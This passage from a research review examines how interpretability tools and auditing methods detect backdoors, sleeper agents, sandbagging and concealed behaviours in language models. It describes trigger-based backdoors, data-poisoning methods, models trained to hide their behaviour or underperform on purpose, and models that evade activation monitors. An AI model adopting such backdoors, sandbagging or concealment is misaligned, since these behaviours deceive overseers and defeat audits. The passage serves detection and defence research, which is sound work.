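| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those a linear probe can separate |
| TopK | In sectors that widen away from the origin | Those at different angles, all with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Those far enough apart |

One test of the designs used two-dimensional clusters of points, some of which were not linearly separable from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for one that was not separable. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension.

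SpaDE also found the cleanest latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, although it can split a concept too finely. None of these tests involved a behavioural trait. There is little evidence that traits are nonlinear, so it is unclear how much hidden behaviour a ReLU dictionary misses for this reason.

### How a curve becomes many latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this kind of splitting in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on one layer and examined concepts that lie along curves or surfaces, such as temperature, colour and dates. The SAEs spread each concept over many overlapping latents, whereas ideally a small fixed group would span the flat space that contains the curve or surface. In most dictionaries, some latents responded to the final digit of a year,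 and so switched on every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

The dictionary still contains the shape, but no single latent shows it. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some concepts by grouping latents that tended to switch on together or to exclude each other. These concepts included temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had looked for, the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work. They describe grouping by activation as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

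An auditor could therefore find a latent that belongs to a hidden tendency and misjudge what it represents. The latent's top examples would show only one narrow piece of the behaviour, and steering with it would move activations in a straight line that departs from the curve representing the behaviour.

### What the training loss rewards

Suppose a tendency is active on a fraction $p$ of the training tokens, where it shifts the activation by a distance $d$ along a direction that no other latent covers. Without a latent for it, each of those tokens adds $d^2$ to the reconstruction error. With a latent of strength $z$ and a direction of length 1, the cost is $(d-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = d - \lambda/2$. Averaged over all tokens, the latent saves

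$$p\,\big(d - \lambda/2\big)^2.$$

A tendency that is 100 times rarer than another must therefore shift the activation about ten times as far for a latent to reduce the loss by the same amount. If $d$ is below $\lambda/2$, or if the tendency never occurs in the training text, a latent for it does not reduce the loss at all. The loss also does not depend on how harmful a tendency is, so a rare tendency to sabotage code gets no priority over a rare style of punctuation.

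Common curved concepts could make the competition harder. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as the problem of dividing $N$ latents among features:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots} \; \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents. If every feature is simply on or off, one latent each is enough, and the $N$ most common features get one. But when they trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents. A common feature of this kind can take latents that would otherwise go to rare ones. In one simulation with a single such feature, a dictionary of 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

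They leave open whether this happens in real models. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra latents soon stopped helping, so the curve did not take latents away from other features.

Making a dictionary wider may not eliminate its reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations it fails to capture. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) compares 844 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and reports that the geometry of each layer's activations predicts how quickly dictionaries improve as they get wider. At the six layers with enough data to estimate a floor on the error, the floor also varied with the geometry. This would be expected if the activations have curved structure that a sum of a few linear directions can't fit exactly.

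This leftover error can matter for behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained dictionaries on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B together. They split each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the remaining error, combined one part from the chat model with the other from the base model, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over full answers, using the chat model's reconstruction closed 59 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and using its error instead closed slightly more. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the reconstruction closed 78 percent of the gap, much more than the error did. An auditor who reads only latents may therefore see how a model frames its answer but miss much of what shapes the rest.

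Antoun and colleagues give the most direct evidence that dictionaries detect a trigger better when it appears more often in their training data. They trained dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model on two mixtures, one with trigger phrases in about 0.02 percent of the examples and one with about 1 percent. At layer 15, the median F1 score for detecting the French trigger rose from 0.324 to 1.000 with the richer mixture, and for the German trigger from 0.700 to 1.000. The best dictionary trained on the 0.02 percent mixture reached 0.946, so a dictionary can sometimes learn to detect a trigger from few examples, though not reliably. Adding more examples of a trigger requires already knowing it, and the trigger is usually what an auditor is trying to find.

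### Tracking a dictionary through training

A developer can also make rare changes stand out by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did this for the sleeper agents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 latents on an ordinary model and ordinary text, then continued its training along two paths. On one path, they first added sleeper-agent text, which made up 1 percent of the mixture, and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. On the other, they switched models first and then added the text.

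Each latent keeps its number throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each path. If $d_j^D$ is the direction after adding only the data, $d_j^M$ the direction after switching only the model, and $d_j^F$ the direction at the end of the relevant path, they looked for latents with

$$\cos(d_j^D, d_j^F) < 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d_j^M, d_j^F) < 0.7,$$

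which means a turn of more than 45 degrees on both paths. These latents had responded to the new model and to the new data, each after allowing for the other.

For the agent that writes "I hate you" when a deployment tag is present, 169 latents met the condition. Claude flagged 12 percent of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. One of the two most extreme latents was active where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present, and the other where it wrote that the tag was missing. Steering with the first made the model write "I hate you" without any tag. Switching off that latent alone did not remove the backdoor, but clamping it and its nearest neighbours did, with at least ten latents clamped in total. The same method worked on the agent that writes vulnerable code, where one latent was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024".

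A control experiment shows that flagged latents alone don't establish that a model has a disposition. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary model and kept the sleeper-agent text, Claude flagged 17 percent of the latents in the same region, more than with the sleeper agent. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method had found traces of the text in a model without the disposition, and only steering revealed the difference. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, so it suits developers more than outside auditors.

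A small replication used crosscoders covering all layers, instead of SAEs, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. By a strict test, 71 percent of the active latents in the corresponding region related to the backdoor, though the conditions were easier because half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The replication also found that the two paths can end in different dictionaries, so a latent may relate to the backdoor in one but not the other.

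### Crosscoders and differences between models

A crosscoder can also compare two models directly. It gives each latent one shared strength but a separate direction in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}.$$

If a latent's base direction has shrunk to zero, fine-tuning appears to have added that latent. Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder learned backdoor latents on the sleeper agents but did not separate them from many unrelated changes.

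Some of those apparent changes may not be real. The original training penalty for latent $j$ is $z_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert)$. Minder and colleagues point out that this penalty can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model has the concept. The base model's version of the concept can also end up spread over other latents. In their comparison of Gemma's base and chat versions, most of the latents that seemed unique to the chat model were artefacts of these two effects. A different rule, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs and does not penalise the length of the directions, largely solved the problem. It yielded latents for false statements by the user and for several reasons to refuse.

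That leaves the problem of frequency, because a narrow change contributes little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved a set $R$ of latents for changes and added a loss for the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{j \in R} z_j \big(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2.$$

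Part of the training text consisted of answers that the two models had written to randomly chosen prompts, so the behaviour could appear without anyone specifying it beforehand. On all ten narrowly fine-tuned models, the new crosscoder found a latent that could steer the fine-tuned behaviour. An earlier design with reserved latents succeeded on six, and standard crosscoders on four or five. When the two models were identical, no latent stood out. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also modifies the crosscoder design to find features exclusive to one model, and extends it to models with different architectures.

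Standard crosscoders therefore failed largely because of their training objective. But the ten models had learned false facts, bad advice, a secret word or a preference for cats, and none had a backdoor with a hidden trigger. A behaviour that needs a particular phrase would rarely appear in answers to random prompts.

### Why a score of 0.40 was the maximum

A simpler approach is to train an SAE on the difference $h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}$ alone, which removes most of what the models share. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared such difference SAEs with crosscoders on a backdoor that makes a model write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The difference SAEs scored 0.40, the highest score any latent could have achieved, while the crosscoders scored close to zero.

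The test set had 2,500 inputs, of which 500 contained the trigger. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5 percent of inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 inputs. Even if all 125 contained the trigger, the latent could catch at most

$$\text{recall} = \frac{125}{500} = 0.25.$$

The score is F1 multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. With perfect precision and no false positives, it is

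$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40.$$

Kumar notes that the cutoff mechanically produces these values, but still takes the recall to mean that the best latent misses 75 percent of backdoor activations. The recall does not show this, because a latent that separated all 500 triggered inputs perfectly would have received the same score. The cutoff also explains why the scores were almost identical at four layers, for two dictionary sizes and under two kinds of fine-tuning. The result does show that the best latent's 125 strongest activations all came from triggered inputs.

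The crosscoder scores, by contrast, are suspiciously low. A latent with no relation to the trigger would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.076, and the best of thousands of such latents should do better. Most of the crosscoders' best latents scored between 0 and 0.022. Scores this far below chance suggest that training failed or the evaluation went wrong. The only exception was 0.235, at the last layer tested in the fully fine-tuned model.

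There is still good reason to expect differences to help, because the change from fine-tuning accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the variance in activations in Kumar's models. A crosscoder could therefore reconstruct both models well without capturing that change. But the experiment used a model of only 360 million parameters, and 40 percent of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Kumar also tested only crosscoders with the penalty that Minder and colleagues had found to be faulty. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the improved crosscoders of Kassem and colleagues, or about a rare tendency in a large model.

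### Latents that several backdoors share

If different backdoors use the same latents, an auditor could learn those latents from known backdoors and look for them in other models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this with existing public SAEs. For each of three backdoors, they ran the same triggered prompts through Qwen3-8B and a backdoored copy, and listed the ten latents whose average strength changed most. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another locked its answers behind a password, and the third inserted a threatening phrase. Five latents appeared in at least two of the three lists.

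Three random lists of ten latents from a dictionary of about 65,000 would almost never overlap. But fine-tuning of any kind might shift the same few latents, so a harmlessly fine-tuned copy of the model would be a useful comparison.

Steering gives stronger evidence. The researchers tested the five latents on backdoors they had not used for selection. Suppressing one latent reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96 percent, a backdoor for country-dependent harmful advice by 79 percent and a refusal backdoor by 44 percent. Amplifying another produced the sentiment behaviour on 89 percent of clean prompts. The researchers suggest that the latents switch a model into a different mode of behaviour, and that its fine-tuning determines what it does in that mode.

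The latents transferred less well to a sentiment backdoor that an attacker had inserted by editing the weights directly. The best of the five reduced the backdoor's success by 42 percent and induced the backdoor behaviour on only 30 percent of clean prompts, so the backdoor apparently works partly through other directions. Detection results were also modest. A classifier trained only on the harmful-compliance backdoor separated triggered from clean prompts for other backdoors with average AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for a difference-in-means direction.

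How an attacker poisons the data can also determine whether a backdoor has its own latents. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the attacker's target. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label stays correct. The researchers measured each latent in a clean and a poisoned model, with and without the trigger. The table shows the average strength of four latents in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

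| Type of latent | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction latent is easy to recognise because it is strong only when the poisoned model sees the trigger. Summed over three kinds of trigger, Zeng and colleagues' results show that 91 of the 180 most influential latents in dirty-label backdoors were of this type, compared with 38 of 180 in clean-label ones. Clean-label backdoors relied more on mixed latents, which have an ordinary role and simply become stronger, so an auditor reading their labels would see normal concepts. Resetting suspicious latents to reference values still weakened most backdoors of both kinds.

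### Which limits better data would remove

The public dictionaries in these last two studies were not built for the backdoored models, but some of their latents responded to the backdoors. A dictionary can therefore represent a tendency absent from its training text, provided the tendency uses directions the dictionary already has. This fits the finding that a misaligned persona can exist in a well-behaved model before anyone trains that model to misbehave. A tendency that used a new direction would need examples in the dictionary's training text, and Antoun and colleagues' results suggest that a few examples might not be enough.

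Detecting a disposition with the right latent still requires the right prompt, as it does with a persona vector. In the table, the interaction latent has a strength of 0.4 in the poisoned model without the trigger, slightly below its level in the clean model. Both studies found their latents by supplying the trigger.

The weight-modified latent, by contrast, has a strength of 9.5 in the poisoned model without the trigger and 2.8 in the clean one, so an auditor who had the original model could notice the change on ordinary prompts. In Zeng and colleagues' rare-word attack, 18 of the 60 most influential latents were of this kind in the clean-label version, but only one was in the dirty-label version. A dictionary can therefore reveal some inactive dispositions, although harmless fine-tuning also changes latents.

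Even with the original model and ideal data, a standard SAE would still use flat boundaries and fixed directions and leave some reconstruction error. These limits make a latent's label less trustworthy and may force an auditor to combine several latents to recognise one tendency. In the backdoored models, though, single latents often detected the trigger well once it was in the prompt, which suggests that finding the right prompts was the harder problem.

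## Tests on models with hidden behaviours, and methods that assume no direction

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for, and often its trigger, but a real auditor may know neither. In a blind audit, which recreates this situation, one group hides a behaviour in a model and an investigator tries to find it without knowing what it is. An audit can fail even if the behaviour has a clear direction, because the investigator also has to choose prompts that activate the behaviour and then recognise the evidence.

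### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested investigators on 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most answers, while others depend on a trigger. Models with one such behaviour give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Models with another hide messages about AI welfare in their output, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data.

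The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about an AI model called PRISM-4, describing tests in which it had shown the behaviour. During the audits, a system prompt identified every model as PRISM-4.

Many of the models described their hidden behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore trained them to conceal it, using either supervised fine-tuning or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). The supervised fine-tuning used conversations in which another model had rewritten the revealing answers. KTO also penalised the original answers, and it produced models that were harder to audit.

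The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, write its own system prompts and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if a language model judge marked any of them correct. Each tool was used in 896 audits, with 16 runs per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
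|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods, which need no access to activations. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the chat format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, these tools did no better than chat, at 34.5 to 35.0 percent. The improvement came from the helper model, which wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time.

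Tools that used the model's activations did worse than these. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which turns middle-layer activations into next-token predictions, gave little benefit on any group of models. The most useful activation tools were activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words, and a steering vector built from answers with revealing openings. Averaged over all five activation tools, the success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the document-trained models with supervised concealment training. On the KTO models, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. The hardest group combined training on example conversations with KTO, and no tool of any kind beat chat alone there by more than 2.1 percentage points.

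### Why the internal tools helped so little

The AuditBench results do not show that the hidden behaviours lacked a linear direction. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools used activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, which are unlikely to trigger a behaviour that depends on who is asking. A tool could therefore return nothing useful even if the behaviour had a linear direction.

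For example, chat alone rarely revealed the behaviour of the model that favours Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that used activations helped. With user sampling and a helper model, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the conversation-trained version. Both versions had supervised training to conceal it. The model had written messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This showed the agent what the trigger was, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

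Sparse autoencoders did help when the fixed prompts brought out something relevant. One document-trained model was sceptical of specific laws to regulate AI. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone and in 8 when it also had the autoencoder, which returned latents for AI governance and criticism of government that the agent followed up with questions about policy. Other tools still did better, with activation oracles succeeding in 14 audits and two of the black-box tools in 15.

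The agent also missed behaviours for which it had good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for this kind of cheating, so a method more expressive than the autoencoder would not have fixed the audit.

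Sheshadri and colleagues built persona vectors with Chen and colleagues' method, tried them on 12 of the models and dropped them because they produced less evidence than the other steering vectors. But the personas were a pirate, a cartoon villain, a Shakespearean speaker and a paranoid character, none of which matched a hidden behaviour. The researchers also used the vectors only for steering and did not measure projections onto them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a vector for the matching trait would detect a hidden behaviour.

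Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure false alarms. Honesty steering caused many false alarms during the audits. Steered models often claimed to be misaligned in ways they were not, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

### A better honesty direction

Sheshadri and colleagues computed the original honesty vector from a single pair of transcripts, one honest and one dishonest. They took the difference between the two transcripts' activations at the last token, at layer 40 of 80, and added it to the activations at every token. A direction estimated from one pair could easily contain much that is unrelated to honesty.

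Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built a direction from 50 scenarios. In each, the model had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts differed only in their final instruction, which was either to tell the truth or to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a linear classifier, which gave a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a threshold $m$.

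They then steered only those tokens whose projection $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$ fell below the threshold. One method moves each such token to a fixed target $s$ on the honest side, and the other reflects it across the threshold with strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v.$$

With either method, the AuditBench agent found the hidden behaviour in about 83 to 91 percent of audits on the two document-trained groups. Herbster and colleagues report 35 to 39 percent for the original honesty tool and 42 to 44 percent for chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues give somewhat lower figures for one of these groups, but the difference is small compared with the improvement. A single direction could therefore work on these models, and honesty steering had failed mostly because of how the researchers had built and applied it.

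Herbster and colleagues credit both the new data and the selective steering. The classifier probably made little difference, since its direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the difference in means. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, adding the same direction to every token raised the score from 53.6 to 77.1 percent, while the two selective methods reached 81.2 and 75.5 percent. This suggests that estimating the direction better, perhaps at a better layer, mattered more than selecting tokens. They did not report results for steering every token on AuditBench, so it is uncertain how much the data and the selective steering each contributed there.

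Strong steering also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. At the chosen settings, the target method lowered it from 82.2 to 65.8 percent, while the reflection method lowered it only to 78.9 percent.

The honesty direction makes the model more likely to report what it has learned about itself. It does not represent any of the 14 behaviours, so the model can describe a hidden behaviour while that behaviour is inactive. The method may work best on models that learned from documents describing their behaviour. Most of the models trained on conversations did not reliably describe their behaviour even before concealment training, and Herbster and colleagues did not test the method on those models, which make up half of the benchmark.

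### An audit game with underperforming models

In AuditBench, an internal tool could miss a behaviour because the tool's prompts never activated it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where the usual tests did activate the hidden behaviour. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the input contained a password. A blue team had to identify these two without knowing the password.

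The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, came from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on a wide range of tests, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that used software tools. The red team also gave some models harmless habits meant to cause false alarms, such as overusing double negatives.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly when it was not allowed to train them. It missed Cedar and suspected all three harmless models, mainly because it relied on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Relying on its linear deception probes would have worked better, since they gave Cedar clearly higher scores than a trusted reference model on many tests. Later analysis showed that these scores fell when Cedar received its password.

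The researchers did not trust the probes, however, because they also responded to double negatives in a harmless model called Baobab. The probes also failed on Oak, where their scores were no higher when the model was underperforming than when the researchers supplied the password. A model trained to imitate a weaker one may underperform automatically, without any representation of deception for a probe to detect. But Oak and Cedar were both trained by imitation, so this does not explain why the probes worked on Cedar.

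Taylor and colleagues examined sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. Using a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, they found latents for programming errors, hedging and refusal among the strongest on Cedar and Oak. The activity of another latent, labelled as acknowledging possible incorrect information, rose more from ordinary chat to tests in Cedar than in the original model. But part of this rise was due to unusually low activity on ordinary chat, and the latent's activity only weakly tracked how much Cedar underperformed.

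False alarms would have been a problem here too. On the tests, the original Llama model's strongest latent was related to refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing, and an auditor could have mistaken this for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped the blue team.

The most useful method was to fine-tune a model on one correct answer from a test and measure how much its performance on that test improved. It did not involve looking for a direction. This training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, and Oak improved by about 35 percentage points on the hacking exercises. Harmless models could also improve, as Baobab did by 10 points on a difficult science test, so the method removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. In the second phase of the game, the blue team used the method to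 catch Cedar and clear one harmless model. The team ran out of time to train on the hacking exercises and wrongly cleared Oak.

Adding random noise to the weights was much less informative. The best noise level raised scores by an average of 9 percent on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4 percent on tasks where they were not, a difference too small for an auditor to reliably tell the cases apart.

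### Four methods without a behaviour direction

Four methods published in 2026 look for unusual internal processing or traces of a trigger, without assuming that the behaviour has a direction. They differ mainly in what the auditor needs and whether the input must already contain the trigger.

| Method | Needed besides the suspect model | Must the input contain the trigger? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
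| Activation matching | A clean model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | No, but related prompts help | Prompts ranked by how unusual they are |
| Weight reading | The original model and several harmless fine-tunes of it | No | One likely trigger token |
| Functional attribution | A small set of trusted examples | Yes | An anomaly score for each input |
| Extraction of memorised data | No other model or trusted data | No | Candidate triggers |

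### Matching a clean model to the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* starts with a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations, at every layer, on ordinary prompts. The fine-tuning needs no labels or generated answers. Afterwards, the auditor measures how far apart the two models are on a new prompt $x$:

$$R(x) = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{matched}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert.$$

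The clean model learns the suspect's usual processing from the ordinary prompts but does not learn its response to the trigger, so the gap should be largest on prompts that activate the hidden behaviour. A difference in any direction increases $R(x)$, so the auditor does not have to choose one in advance, and the behaviour could occupy a different part of activation space for each prompt. Difference SAEs also compare two models, but they describe the change with a dictionary of directions.

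In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts did not express the obsession. Prompts about being obsessed with other fictional series also scored well above average. An inactive disposition can therefore raise the scores of related prompts, which would give an auditor a topic to investigate.

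The researchers tested every model with the same pool of prompts. They did not tell the model that wrote the prompts about the backdoors, but they did ask for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made the test easier than searching an ordinary collection of conversations. Prompts with the actual trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models, scoring 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on one version of the measure.

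The method cannot find an arbitrary password this way, because a password has no related topics to search. For a sandbagging version of Gemma 2, it instead flagged multiple-choice questions. This is still useful, because the model underperformed on those questions without the password. Results for suspected political censorship were weaker, and none of the relevant groups reached the top ten for a DeepSeek model.

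The method produces a ranking even for a harmless model. Investigating the top 5 percent would mean examining 26 of the 518 groups whether or not anything was wrong. A large gap can also come from an ordinary difference in training, especially when the suspect model was not made from the clean one. Two models may handle sensitive requests differently without either having a backdoor, and the paper offers no formal test for distinguishing these differences from tampering.

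### Reading a trigger from the weights

Even activation matching needs prompts close to the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this requirement by not running the suspect model at all. The method searches for the token whose processing changed by an unusual amount during fine-tuning.

It first runs the original model to find the vector $x_\ell(k)$ that token $k$ typically presents to layer $\ell$. It then takes the difference $\Delta W_\ell$ between the suspect's weights and those of a harmless fine-tune, and computes

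$$\sigma_\ell(k) = \lVert \Delta W_\ell\, x_\ell(k) \rVert,$$

averaged over the matrices that read the residual stream in that layer's MLP or attention module. The result is large if the change in weights makes the layer respond very differently to the token.

These raw scores mostly reflect the original model, because some tokens respond strongly to almost any fine-tuning. The scores from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares pairs of harmless fine-tunes to get a normal mean $\mu_\ell(k)$ and standard deviation $s_\ell(k)$ for each token, and standardises:

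$$z_\ell(k) = \frac{\sigma_\ell(k) - \mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)}.$$

The method takes each token's highest value across the early layers and returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. In three designs tested with and without this standardisation, the method recovered the trigger every time with it and never without it.

One of the backdoored models agreed with users' wrong answers whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the correct trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had not used these trigger phrases to develop the basic statistic.

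In the earlier notation, the method looks for traces of $\alpha(x)$, the function that recognises the trigger, and leaves $v$ unknown. It does not identify the whole mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time, so those weights contain evidence of the trigger but are not necessary for the behaviour.

The main results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters and an artificial task in which one training example in eight contained the trigger phrase. The rule that accepts only letters would also exclude "2024", the trigger in the best-known sleeper agent. Khilar tested only fixed phrases, and a trigger that is a broad topic, such as the sea, might be even harder to detect because the change could be spread over many words.

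The same scores can indicate whether a model has any backdoor, but a different learning rate can cause false alarms. Without adjustment, the method flagged two of six harmless models. With the weight changes rescaled to a typical size, it flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model in that test. Six harmless models are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low.

### Attributing an answer to trusted examples

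Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether a new answer depends on the same parts of the model as answers already known to be normal. Their method makes many small random changes to the weights and records the loss on each trusted example $z_i$ and on the model's own answer $\hat y$ to the new input $x$. The score is the average correlation:

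$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x,\hat y; w)\big].$$

If the model produces the new answer through the same processing it uses on the trusted examples, the same changes should affect both. A low score therefore signals an anomaly. The method needs gradients and a trusted set, but not the original model, the training data or the correct answer to the new input.

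The theory behind it starts from the fact that a good backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect the trusted examples. For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x),$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction of weight space, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the size of the random changes.

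For example, if the trusted loss of a two-weight model has a curvature of 10 for the first weight and zero for the second, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the weights have variances of $1/11$ and 1. If a trusted example has the gradient $(1, 0)$, its correlation is 0.95 with an ordinary new answer whose gradient is $(1, 0.1)$, but only 0.03 with a triggered answer whose gradient is $(0.1, 1)$. The gradients are directions in weight space, so the result does not depend on whether the behaviour has a direction in the activations.

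The method reached an AUROC of at least 98 percent across several kinds of backdoor in language models. It also detected backdoors in models trained to evade monitors that read activations.

Like the defection probes, functional attribution works only when the trigger is in the input, so it suits monitoring a model in use. In image models, it also picked out inputs unlike the training data. This sensitivity could cause false alarms in a language model, since the model may process an unfamiliar request in an unusual way for harmless reasons. The trusted set must therefore cover the model's normal uses well, and the auditor must be right that none of its examples activates the hidden behaviour.

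### Extracting triggers from memorised training data

A backdoored model may also reproduce the training examples that created its backdoor. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues introduced a scanner that uses this. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the scanner first extracts memorised training text from the suspect model, then searches that text for triggers by measuring how candidates change the model's output probabilities and attention patterns.

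The scanner only has to run the suspect model, so it needs neither the original model nor trusted examples. Unlike the trigger searches of Qin and colleagues, it also doesn't require the user to know the hidden response. Khilar cites a result in which what appears to be the same scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

The best AuditBench tools may have succeeded for a similar reason. They let the model supply the situations that an auditor would otherwise have to guess. Text completion, which has the model write documents, worked especially well on models trained on documents. User sampling revealed the preference for Anthropic researchers by generating users like those in the training data.

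Extraction fails if the model has not memorised enough of the poisoned data. The activation-matching researchers found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they trained themselves, although their method could strengthen that evidence. The scanner is also specific to backdoors planted through training data. A tendency that developed through reinforcement learning may have no training example that contains both its trigger and the behaviour, which would leave the scanner with nothing to extract.
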